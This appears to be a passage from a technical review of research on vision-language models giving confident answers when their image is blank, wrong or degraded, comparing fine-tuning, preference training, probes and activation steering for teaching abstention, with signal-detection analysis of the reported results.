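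In an early study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this version. On a sample of training questions, the right image ranked first 94% of the time, up from 75%, but the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The term for the blank image is the same for all five candidates, so it cancels out, and the training doesn't teach the model what to say without evidence. A model can evidently get better at linking answers to the right images and still not decline to answer when the image is wrong.

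The first stage of the final method is simpler and adjusts only the projector, so that a question's representation is closer to that of its own image than to those of other images. The paper's proof does not cover this version, and the stage seems to add little. In the early study, the mirage rate was 9.7% with the second stage alone and 9.4% with both. TIDE's effect thus comes mainly from supervised examples of declining to answer.

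GPT-5.5 judges each response using the question and a caption of the image the model was given. A response always counts as a mirage if it claims to see the absent subject. Otherwise, it counts if it doesn't mention the problem with the image and, when the image is the wrong one, doesn't describe what it shows either. To check these judgments, two people labeled 420 responses without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.5's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It flagged 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 60% of the mirages it flagged, so the published rates are probably too high. On the development questions, the mirage rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 39.4% to 11.8% by the human labels and from 44.8% to 13.9% by GPT-5.5's labels.

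### Which examples matter

The researchers trained ten open models, some of them several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. On 1,000 new questions, training lowered the mirage rate for blank and wrong images in every configuration. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Larger models also improved. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's mirage rate fell from 28.1% to 10.1%, and it declined to answer for 4.6% of valid images.

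False abstention on valid images varies a lot between runs, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it abstained on 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

To find out which examples produce the effect, the researchers repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with some of them left out.

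| Training examples | Mirages, all kinds | Blank image | Wrong image, same source | Wrong image, other source | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and wrong, same source | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
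| Valid and wrong, other source | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, with refusals of unanswerable text questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on valid images alone made the model answer almost everything. The target answers are typically three tokens long, so the model may have learned to give a bare answer every time. Telling the original model to answer directly has a similar effect, raising its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

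The model trained on valid and blank images learned only to recognize black rectangles. It stopped describing them but still gave mirages for more than nine in ten wrong images. Learning to refuse in general didn't help much either. When the unanswerable examples paired a valid image with a text question that had no answer, the mirage rate was 77.3%, higher than before any training. The wrong images used in training didn't need to be carefully chosen, since random ones reduced the rate to 5.8%.

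The important condition seems to be that the same question appears both with and without its evidence, because then no rule based on the question alone can minimize the loss. The same condition would apply to preference pairs.

The training also transfers to some kinds of missing evidence it did not include. In the table, training on wrong images from the same source nearly eliminated mirages on wrong images from other sources. The early study's second stage left out wrong images from other sources, but the mirage rate on them still fell from 24.4% to 5.4%.

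When the researchers left one of the ten sources out of training completely and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the original model. Chest X-rays improved least, from 29.3% to 20.8%. On pathology slides, the model declined 59% of the valid images. On MMStar, the multiple-choice benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed at about 57%. The researchers built the wrong-image versions of MMStar differently from the training data, so this is the best check that the model had not just learned how they choose images.

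As valid images became blurrier, the model trained with both stages declined more of them, from 29% to 63%, although its training included no blurred images. Declining is reasonable if the blur hides the answer, but the test doesn't establish when it does. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and edited figures, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, so learning to decline did not improve the model's reading of images it did have. HallusionBench also has 178 questions with no image, where declining counts as correct. The trained model declined 45% of these and the original declined none. A model that almost always recognizes a black image may therefore still answer more than half of the questions that come without an image.

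### Did the model get better at telling the cases apart?

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.4% of questions with valid images. After both training stages, it answered an average of 85.2% over four seeds. Counting an answer to a valid image as a hit and a mirage as a false alarm gives a d′ for each kind of missing evidence.

| | Mirages before | Mirages after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
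| Blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.30 | 3.70 |
| Wrong image, other source | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.66 | 2.86 |
| Wrong image, same source | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.26 | 1.74 |

Sensitivity improves greatly only for blank images. A uniformly black picture must be among the easiest things for a vision encoder to detect, so the original model could probably already recognize one but didn't respond to it correctly. Sensitivity barely changes for wrong images from other sources. It seems to fall for wrong images from the same source, and the drop in mirages looks like the result of a stricter criterion.

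The fall in d′ is less certain than it looks. These rates are averages over four runs that differ greatly in how often the model declines to answer, and calculating d′ from averaged rates tends to understate it. Averaging doesn't fully explain the fall, though, because the single run with all four kinds of example in the earlier table shows a similar one, from 2.47 to 1.72.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes evidence varies equally in all conditions. The researchers took one trained model and lowered its score for the first token of a refusal, which moves only its threshold. It then declined 10.0% of valid images instead of 29.2%, and its overall mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Its d′ under the formula rises from 2.10 to 2.55, although its ability to discriminate has not changed. A fall of 0.5 after training that made the model stricter could also come from a change in threshold.

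The judge also applies different rules to valid and wrong images. If the original model describes a wrong image, the judge does not count the response as a mirage, but it can still count an equally irrelevant response to a valid image as an answer. The early study allows a fairer comparison because its judge also recorded whether each response gave a substantive answer. Before training, the model gave a substantive answer for 98.2% of valid images and 69.5% of wrong images from the same source, for a d′ of 1.59. After training with the second stage alone, the figures were 87.4% and 23.3%, for a d′ of 1.87, a rise within the margin of error. For wrong images from other sources, which this version had not trained on, d′ rose from 1.86 to 2.75.

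This measure is also biased, because the original model often pointed out the problem and then answered anyway, which counts here as a false alarm. Still, it suggests that training helped more with images from other sources than the first calculation shows. Neither calculation shows a clear gain for wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, which are the most dangerous in practice.

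The model's errors after training also seem to come from a limited ability to tell images apart. In the early study, the sources with the most mirages for same-source images also tended to be those where the model declined valid images most often (a rank correlation of 0.82). Pathology and radiology had the highest rates of both errors, and documents and scene text had the lowest. A model that can't tell two X-rays apart has to make one error or the other. The correlation is based on only ten sources, with 39 questions each.

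### Detectors that leave the model unchanged

If training gave the model new information about missing evidence, the original model with a detector attached should do worse than the trained model. The researchers tried eight published detectors, each of which blocks the original model's answer when it flags the image as not fitting the question.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages | Valid images declined | Valid images answered correctly |
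|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, distinguished valid from missing images as well as TIDE did. The probe, which reads the original model's activations, did almost as well. An instruction to abstain when the image was inadequate, with no training or detector, gave a mirage rate of 7.0% and a false abstention rate of 38.0%. Much of the information TIDE uses was therefore already in the original model, provided that the probe detects missing evidence and not something that accompanies it.

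TIDE was more accurate, because a detector can only discard an answer, while training can also improve it. For other models, TIDE also reduced mirages more. At equal false abstention, its mirage rate was clearly lower than the SigLIP detector's in nine of 13 configurations and clearly higher in only one. Among the models in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate before training, which makes it the easiest for a detector to correct.

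### Preference pairs on altered images

Several preference methods also change what the model sees, though none of the four described here has a clear equivalent of TIDE's test with blank and wrong images. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers an object in a photograph until a detector no longer finds it, then asks the model for ten descriptions and keeps the image for training if at least five mention the hidden object. A typical image is a bathroom with the sink covered. The model then writes two continuations of the same description. The preferred one mentions only objects that the detector finds, and the rejected one includes an absent object.

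On a benchmark of about 800 such images, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the hidden object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% after. When asked directly whether the object was visible, it wrongly answered yes 52.2% of the time before training and 28.1% after. All of the benchmark's questions are about absent objects, so it yields false alarms but no hits, and d′ can't be calculated. The main results also omit object recall and blank or unrelated images.

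The training pairs include the bathroom with its sink covered, but not the same bathroom with the sink visible and a preferred caption that mentions it. A model could satisfy them by no longer mentioning sinks in bathrooms. It could also learn to recognize the covering, since the researchers made the training and test images the same way, though from different photographs.

They also tried a version that adds the missing comparison by training the model to give the same description a higher probability with the original photograph than with the altered one. Together with another set of preference pairs, this reduced mentions of hidden objects to 8.6% and false yes answers to 13.5%. But most of the description is still true of the altered photograph, and the loss makes those parts less likely too. They observe that the model becomes more conservative and gives shorter descriptions.

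*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) teaches almost the opposite response to poor evidence. The model generates both responses in each preference pair. In one type of pair, the preferred response comes from the image plus an enlarged crop of the region the model attended to, and the rejected response comes from a copy of the image with that region erased. In the other, the preferred response comes from the clean image and the rejected response from a noisy copy. The loss for this second type uses the noisy copy as input, so the model learns to answer a noisy image as if it were clear.

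After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 score on POPE rose from 85.1 to 87.4, and the share of its AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. At moderate noise, the trained model scored more than four points above the original on POPE. Zhang and colleagues also show the model answering correctly about images so degraded that people have trouble recognizing them. These answers may reflect better vision, but a model can also answer correctly by guessing what the scene probably contains. The main results don't include object recall in captions or a test where the right response is to decline. Training a model to give the clear-image answer when noise has destroyed the evidence encourages mirages.

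C²-DPO varies a caption instead of the image. Ko and colleagues turned their caption-removal test into a training signal, based on how much the caption widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses:

gain = margin(image, question, caption) − margin(image, question)

One added loss term, −log σ(gain), rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. Another applies ordinary DPO without the caption, so that the model can't increase the gain just by weakening its preference in that case. On Object HalBench, a test of hallucinated objects in descriptions, 4.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 5.9% after ordinary DPO on the same captioned data. For the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the share was 1.6%, compared with 2.5%. The image was always present in this training too, and the main results don't include object recall.

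Replacing the caption with the picture would not be enough to apply the same idea to images. The second added term keeps the model preferring the correct description even when it has less information. With no picture, the right response would be to decline, but neither response in these pairs does that.

### Questions that assume an absent object

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is the color of the chair?" about images with no chair. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption in only 5.9% of these cases. Yet when asked directly whether a plausible but absent object was in the image, it correctly answered no 58.5% of the time.

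Their method, HalluVL-DPO, produces preferred and rejected answers by giving the model correct and incorrect hints about what the image shows. A second language model rates how much the two answers differ. In the weighted version, pairs that clearly differ count up to three times as much as near-paraphrases. Unlike HII-DPO's pairs, this training set also contains questions that correctly assume an object is visible, so a model that rejected every assumption would do badly on it.

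After training with the weighted version, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 84.7% of the false assumptions, but the share of present objects it recognized fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. Because the study reports results for both present and absent objects, d′ can be calculated for two comparisons. The first is between direct questions about present objects and direct questions about plausible absent ones. The second uses a different benchmark, CP-Bench, and is between questions with true assumptions and questions with false ones.

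| Model | d′, direct questions, before | After | d′, questions with an assumption, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.85 | 1.90 | accepted nearly every assumption | 1.22 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.43 | 2.47 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

Training left sensitivity almost unchanged on direct questions. On questions that assume an object is present, sensitivity rose substantially in both Qwen models, which a stricter criterion alone would not produce. The models could already tell present objects from absent ones when asked directly, and preference training seems to have taught them to use that ability when a question assumes the object is there. This supports the view that training connects existing information to the response, and the training here is preference training, unlike TIDE's.

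The gain has limits, since Qwen2-VL-7B accepted only 69.6% of the true assumptions after training, down from 88.0%. Khayatan and colleagues always supply a relevant image, so their main results don't show whether the trained models would notice a blank or unrelated one. For captions, they report CHAIR but not object recall.

### Teaching responses that the model would never write

Developers could build preference pairs from TIDE's examples, marking a refusal as preferred when the image is missing and an answer as preferred when it is present. Whether DPO could learn from such pairs depends partly on how likely the model already is to refuse. Preference data are on-policy when the model being trained is reasonably likely to write the responses itself.

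Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this matters because DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed from the frozen copy, not by how probable it is. If the preferred response starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and training multiplies that by 10³⁰, its score rises from 0 to 6.9 with β at 0.1. If the rejected response's score stays at 0, the pair's weight in further training falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Learning from the pair has then almost stopped, but the model would still write the preferred response only once in ten billion attempts.

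Their solution, OPA-DPO, begins with supervised training. GPT-4V corrects the model's own responses with as few changes as possible, and the model trains on the corrected versions and on reference answers before DPO begins. Results on AMBER show what each step contributes.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Responses with a hallucination | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| After the supervised step | 23.2% | 52.8% |
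| After the supervised step and DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| After DPO alone | 22.6% | 48.0% |

The last two rows have almost the same recall, so the lower hallucination rate with the supervised step isn't simply due to naming fewer objects. Part of the difference may come from the additional training. The supervised step reduced hallucinations without lowering recall, and recall fell only when DPO followed it.

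On POPE's adversarial questions, the published accuracy and precision imply that the fully trained model answers yes for 68% of objects that are present, down from 80%, and for 3% of objects that are absent, down from 10%. Its d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.34, about the same increase Lee found by changing only the threshold of the same base model.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for on-policy data. They measured how strongly the original model already favored the preferred response in each pair. It favored the rejected response in 68% of pairs based on human corrections and in 8.5% of their own pairs of enlarged and erased images. They conclude that their pairs are easier to learn from, but a model has less to learn from a preference it already holds.

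Models differ in how often they abstain before preference training. In TIDE's early study, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused in some form in 42% of its responses to blank and wrong images, so developers could use its own refusals as preferred responses. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which declined only 0.7% of He and Chen's unanswerable questions, would probably need supervised examples of refusing before DPO could have much effect.

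## Whether probes detect missing evidence or a correlate of it

The second view, that preference training only connects an existing signal to the response, depends on what probes find in models before that training. A probe learns any rule that separates the two groups of examples it is fitted on. If the unanswerable questions are also longer, or come with darker pictures, a probe can score well by detecting length or darkness.

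### Labels inferred from two runs

When nobody has sent an image, a description of one is plainly a mirage, and Asadi and colleagues counted mirages in this way. When the image is there, a model may still answer from the question alone, and its response looks the same as one based on the image. *Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, looks for these hidden cases in the activations. The researchers ran each question with its image and again without it, then used the two responses to label the first one:

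- It was mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words. "Similar" meant a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no words in common.
- It was not a mirage if, without the image, the model wrote that it could not answer or was unsure because the image was missing.
- It was ambiguous, and the researchers left it out, if the model answered confidently both times but the answers or their wording differed.

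This label only approximates whether a model relied on the image, and it can be wrong in both directions. A model may guess "no" when asked whether a missing X-ray shows pneumonia, then see the X-ray, find clear lungs, and correctly answer "no" again. This case is labeled a mirage even though the model used the image. The label can also miss a model that asks for the X-ray when it is missing but ignores it when it is there.

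The researchers tried two other labeling schemes and dropped them because probe accuracy fell substantially. The discarded labels may have been noisier, but the researchers still chose the final label partly because probes could predict it.

Another difficulty is that most of these probes read runs in which the model always received the right image, so no evidence was missing. They test whether activations reveal that a model is not using its evidence, which is different from whether the question is answerable. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* avoids this problem by blanking or swapping the images, which establishes when the evidence is missing.

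### What the four probes found

To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If the original and its rewordings produced at least one mirage-like response and at least one non-mirage response, they kept one of each as a pair. The two examples in a pair share the same image and nearly the same question but have opposite labels. This left 164 training examples for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and 738 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A third model and a fourth benchmark produced too few non-mirage responses to use.

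The first probe was a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, and the second a small two-layer network. The third was a weighted sum over all layers at once. The fourth used the difference between two runs. These are their accuracies after training on the pairs, with chance at 50%:

| Probe | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, three benchmarks | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
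| One layer, weighted sum | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| One layer, small network | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| All layers, weighted sum | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Difference between runs | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words of the response only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

The difference probe does not compare the two paraphrases. It takes one question and subtracts its activations without the image from its activations with the image:

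Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

Part of its advantage is statistical, because subtracting the second run removes variation that both runs share. Suppose the topic of a question shifts an activation by the same amount in both runs, with a standard deviation of 3 across questions, and each run adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that mirages differ from other responses by 2, but only in the run with the image. A probe on that run alone would be right 63% of the time, and a probe on the difference between the runs would be right 92% of the time.

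The other reason is that the label comes from comparing the same two runs. The two responses are nearly identical for a mirage, while for a non-mirage one is an answer and the other is usually a complaint about the missing image. If the activations from each run include that run's own response, the probe only has to learn the labeling rule. The paper does not specify which response the no-image run contains. If both runs contain the same text, the result is more interesting, because only the image differs. Even then, the 97% would not measure information available to a model answering a user, because that model has only one run.

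That leaves the single-run probes, which scored 57% to 75%. Their activations come from a pass over the whole conversation, including the finished response, and the best results usually came from averaging over the response's words. Such an average contains a lot of information about what the model wrote. As a control, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the responses. After training on the paraphrase pairs, it scored 45% to 67%. They report that the single-layer weighted sum beat it everywhere, but in their own results for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the training set had 18 examples, the control scored 66.7% and a probe of one type of layer output scored 63.3%.

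When the researchers trained on all labeled responses instead of the pairs, the word classifier outscored the single-layer weighted sum on the main activations for both models on every benchmark. Using the pairs clearly removed many verbal cues. But counting words and word pairs misses tone, length and most of the meaning, all of which averaged activations can carry. A stronger control would run the same responses through the model with an unrelated image and fit the same probe. If accuracy stayed the same, the signal would be in the text.

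The accuracies for attention heads are also inflated, because the paper reports the best test score among all heads at all layers. On 100 test questions, the best of a thousand independent probes that guess at random would score about 66%. Averaging over several splits reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

Probes detected no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for the paraphrase pairs, because the encoder processes the image without the question, so both members of a pair produce identical activations there but have opposite labels. The result is informative only for the larger set of responses, where the images vary more.

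### Two kinds of mirage, as a hypothesis

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. In a text-bias mirage, the model answers from patterns in the wording without using visual information. In a spurious-image mirage, it forms a false internal picture and answers as if it were seeing it. The distinction matters for training because cleaning up predictable questions would help only with the first kind.

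The main evidence is that probes work best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples there needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that VQA-RAD contains mostly spurious-image mirages and the other two a mixture, which would blur the signal. They also measure how much the question's wording helps the model find the correct answer a*:

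PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, and mirages were more common where it was low. But PHI measures only how much the question favors the correct answer, so a question that strongly suggests a wrong answer also gets a low PHI, even though a model that gives that answer is relying on text.

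A more direct check went against the hypothesis. If the two kinds had separate directions, probes should improve when trained on one kind at a time. The researchers split MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA by whether a person would need the image, but probe accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They respond that a model's needs may differ from a person's. They present the separate directions as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests, and three benchmarks that differ in many other ways can't support more than that.

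### When the image or the question gives away the label

The probes of He and Chen avoid one of these problems because they read the activations before the model writes anything. Their labels also directly record whether a question can be answered. The remaining worry is that the method researchers use to make questions unanswerable can leave traces.

He and Chen tested for such traces by fitting probes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations when the model received only the question or only the image. Neither input alone should be enough to tell whether the image answers the question. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

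| Test set | What makes the questions unanswerable | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTabMWP, part of TUBench | Someone blanked out cells in a table | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| MMAAD, part of MM-UPD | The correct option is gone | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| MMIASD, part of MM-UPD | The options do not fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MMIVQD, part of MM-UPD | The image does not fit the question | 50.0% | 74.7% |
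| UNK-VQA | Several edits to images or questions | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| VAD-R | The photograph lacks the detail | 48.2% | 47.6% |

In UTabMWP, a blank cell is missing evidence only if the question is about that cell. But the answerable tables have no blank cells, so a probe can identify the unanswerable ones by detecting any blank cell, regardless of the question. High accuracy would therefore not indicate that the model had compared the question with the table.

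VAD-R passes the audit, partly because He and Chen had already filtered its questions using the same kind of question-only probe on the same model. The audit also can't detect a shortcut that needs both the image and the question. Unanswerable questions in VAD-R are often about small or distant things, so a probe might be detecting the object's size or the question's difficulty rather than missing evidence.

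Research on text models has found the same difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a classifier can predict hallucinations by spotting questions of an unanswerable type, without learning anything about what the model knows. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained detector of false objects in image descriptions fell to 52.7% accuracy on groups of examples chosen so that the usual shortcuts no longer worked.

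A probe may also be comparing the image with the question itself, rather than detecting a comparison the model has made. The model's activations contain information about both, and a probe could use it to determine whether they match. Miah and colleagues compared questions with image patches at each layer of CLIP, a separate image–text model. Their method sorted images into relevant, irrelevant and blank with 83.5% accuracy, where always choosing "irrelevant" would score 50%. It used none of the vision-language models' activations, so separating these images does not require a model that computes whether it has the relevant evidence.

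### Scores on unfamiliar questions

A signal of missing evidence should still work when the evidence is missing for a new reason. Rep2Act mostly fails this test, and so does the older classifier based on first-token scores. For the 3B model, Rep2Act's AUROC fell from 93.0% on VAD-R to 57.2% on TUBench and 57.7% on UNK-VQA. The older classifier's AUROC fell from 90.7% to 57.1% and 55.6%. A drop in AUROC from 93% to 57% corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 2.1 to about 0.25. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the drop.

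He and Chen nevertheless say that Rep2Act generalizes effectively, citing an average F1 of 53.3% on TUBench, which is higher than GPT-4o's. This F1 is calculated with "unanswerable" as the positive class, so a model that called every question unanswerable would score about 65%.

The drop could have several causes. TUBench includes screenshots of code and geometry problems, which a three-billion-parameter model may not process well enough to detect what is missing. The classifier may have learned features specific to VAD-R's photographs. Or the model may have no general signal for missing evidence, only separate ones for tiny objects, mismatched pictures and ill-formed questions.

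*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, October 2026) tested a broader set of signals on 10,000 UNK-VQA examples, using a frozen copy of InstructBLIP, an older open model. The signals included the model's confidence, CLIP's score for how well the image matched the question, and probes of the model's internal representations. Every AUROC fell between 0.50 and 0.54. A small neural network reached 0.77 on its training data but 0.51 on the test data, so it had mostly memorized examples.

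Their most useful experiment distinguishes whether the model uses the visual evidence from whether that evidence is enough to answer the question. They masked the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random mask of the same size, so the model was using the relevant region. But the size of the drop predicted whether a question was answerable no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5004. If a photograph shows two men and the question asks what "the man" is holding, the model's answer can depend heavily on the image even though the image doesn't show which man is meant. The test is cruder than it looks, though, because the pipeline found a region to mask in only 55% of cases and counted the others as having no mask.

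No signal was reliable across all kinds of unanswerable question. Confidence reached an AUROC of 0.60 on replaced images but 0.48 on partly masked ones, where all five methods compared were near chance. In only 23% of the unanswerable questions did the image lack the information needed to answer. The others were unclear, had several plausible answers or needed outside knowledge. Testing only the questions with missing information helped little, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56.

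These results don't refute He and Chen, who found their signal in the later layers of the language model. Kim and colleagues probed InstructBLIP's representation of the question and the component that passes visual information to its language model. They note that answerability information may exist in a form their probes could not recover. But Rep2Act, which uses the later layers of a newer model, reached only 57.7% on UNK-VQA. The strong evidence for an existing signal is therefore limited to VAD-R.

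### Steering a model toward abstention

In a causal test, researchers change a model's activations and observe how its output changes. The clearest experiments so far are on text models. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave two open models a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones at each layer and at several positions after the prompt, which gave them many candidate directions. They then added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "un".

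Adding a large multiple of this direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. If an answer counts as a "yes", the criterion c is −1.46 with the direction subtracted and 1.76 with it added. With the direction added, d′ is only 0.19, so the passage has little effect on whether the models answer.

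The direction controls abstention, but Lavi and colleagues chose it for that. Its performance as a detector is better evidence that it is related to missing information. On datasets not used to derive it, its recall of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. With recalibrated thresholds, it also worked fairly well on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as subjectivity (F1 scores of 71% to 79%), and less well on questions with false assumptions (59% to 62%). The instruction complicates this too, because a model about to write "unanswerable" may already represent that decision. The direction could reflect the coming response, while the model judges the evidence elsewhere.

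Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues tried steering LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, in *Dr. No* (November 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. To find features linked to abstention, they compared unanswerable questions on which the model had chosen "Unanswerable" with answerable questions it had answered correctly. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998.

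The selection makes that number hard to interpret, since the two groups differ both in their evidence and in whether the model was about to abstain. It also excludes the most informative cases, in which the model answers an unanswerable question anyway. A feature that tracks missing evidence should be active in those cases, while one that tracks the decision to abstain should be inactive. He and Chen's direct-answering probe is less exposed to this problem because the 3B model went on to answer 87% of the unanswerable test questions, so the probe can't have been detecting mainly a decision to abstain.

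Dr. No strengthens three abstention features and weakens three features linked to answering, and it does both more strongly when the abstention features are already active. On UNK-VQA, the researchers compared it with a logit bias, which adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option and so changes only the threshold for abstaining.

| LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
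|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Logit bias of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Logit bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Random features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6, so the choice of features matters. But changing the criterion alone could achieve most of Dr. No's gain. By interpolation between the two biases, a model that declined 50.3% of unanswerable questions would answer about 30.0% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 31.5% under Dr. No.

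The results also vary with what makes a question unanswerable. On MM-UPD, a model scores only if it answers the answerable version of a question and declines the unanswerable one. Dr. No raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6% when the image didn't fit the question. When the correct option was missing, Dr. No scored 30.2% and the logit bias scored 37.5%, even though the examples used to find the features included such questions.

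Hasanov and colleagues also reworded the "Unanswerable" option to check whether the features merely favored that word. They report similar gains for each wording. For "The image does not provide enough information", however, the harmonic mean calculated from their reported rates falls from 38.4 to 36.4, but they list a rise from 34.8 to 38.4. Even a consistent gain would show only that the features favor abstaining, whatever the reason.

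Steering tests whether an internal signal affects the response, and a probe tests whether the signal varies with the evidence. Both can succeed even if the model judges the evidence some other way, or doesn't judge it at all. For example, a direction might represent general reluctance to answer, with slightly higher values for unanswerable questions because they are harder. Adding to it would make the model decline any question, including those it could answer.

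### What would settle the point

A better experiment would pass the evidence through the signal. Researchers could give a model the same question with its own image and with the wrong one, and record the activations just before the response. They would then change the run with the wrong image in one respect, by giving it the other run's value along the proposed direction d (scaled to length 1):

h′ = h(wrong) + [ (h(right) − h(wrong)) · d ] d

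One test replaces the activation's value along the probe's direction, in a run without the right image, with the value from a run that has it. If the model had declined and now answers, it uses information about the image along that direction to decide whether to answer. The reverse swap should make it decline even with the right image. Taking the values from real runs avoids changes so large that the model refuses everything. Swaps of the same size along random directions should have much less effect.

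Holding the activation along the probe's direction at its average for every question would show whether the model uses it to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For example, a model might answer 90% of answerable questions and 20% of unanswerable ones, a d′ of 2.1. If the direction reflects only a general willingness to answer, d′ should stay near 2.1 when the activation is held constant. If it encodes whether the evidence is present, the two rates should move closer together, perhaps to 70% and 50%, where d′ is 0.5.

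For preference training, the decisive test would find the probe's direction before training, then hold the activation along it constant in the trained model. If training connected an existing signal to the response, this should undo most of the gain in d′, including on kinds of missing evidence absent from both the probe's data and the training pairs. If the trained model keeps its gain, either the original probe had found a correlate, or training had moved the signal or created another route to the same decision.

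## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Holding a direction constant would show whether a model still depends on the signal of missing evidence it had before preference training. Probing the same model before and after training is easier and would show whether the signal itself changed.

### The same probe before and after

To compare the base and trained models, researchers fit a probe on the base model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, apply it unchanged to the trained model, and then fit a new probe on the trained model. They also need to measure how well each model's answers separate the two kinds of question. The forced-choice formula used for blindsight converts a probe's AUROC into a d′ that can be compared with the d′ of the model's answers. If the probe has a d′ of 1.8 and the model's choices to answer or decline have a d′ of 0.8, the activations contain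 much more information about answerability than the behavior shows. The three views of preference training predict different combinations of results.

| What training does | Base probe on base model | Base probe on trained model | New probe on trained model | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model say less | Any level | About the same | About the same | Stricter criterion, same d′ |
| Connects an existing signal to the response | High | About the same | About the same | d′ rises toward the probe's |
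| Creates a new ability | Near chance | Near chance | Clearly higher | d′ rises |

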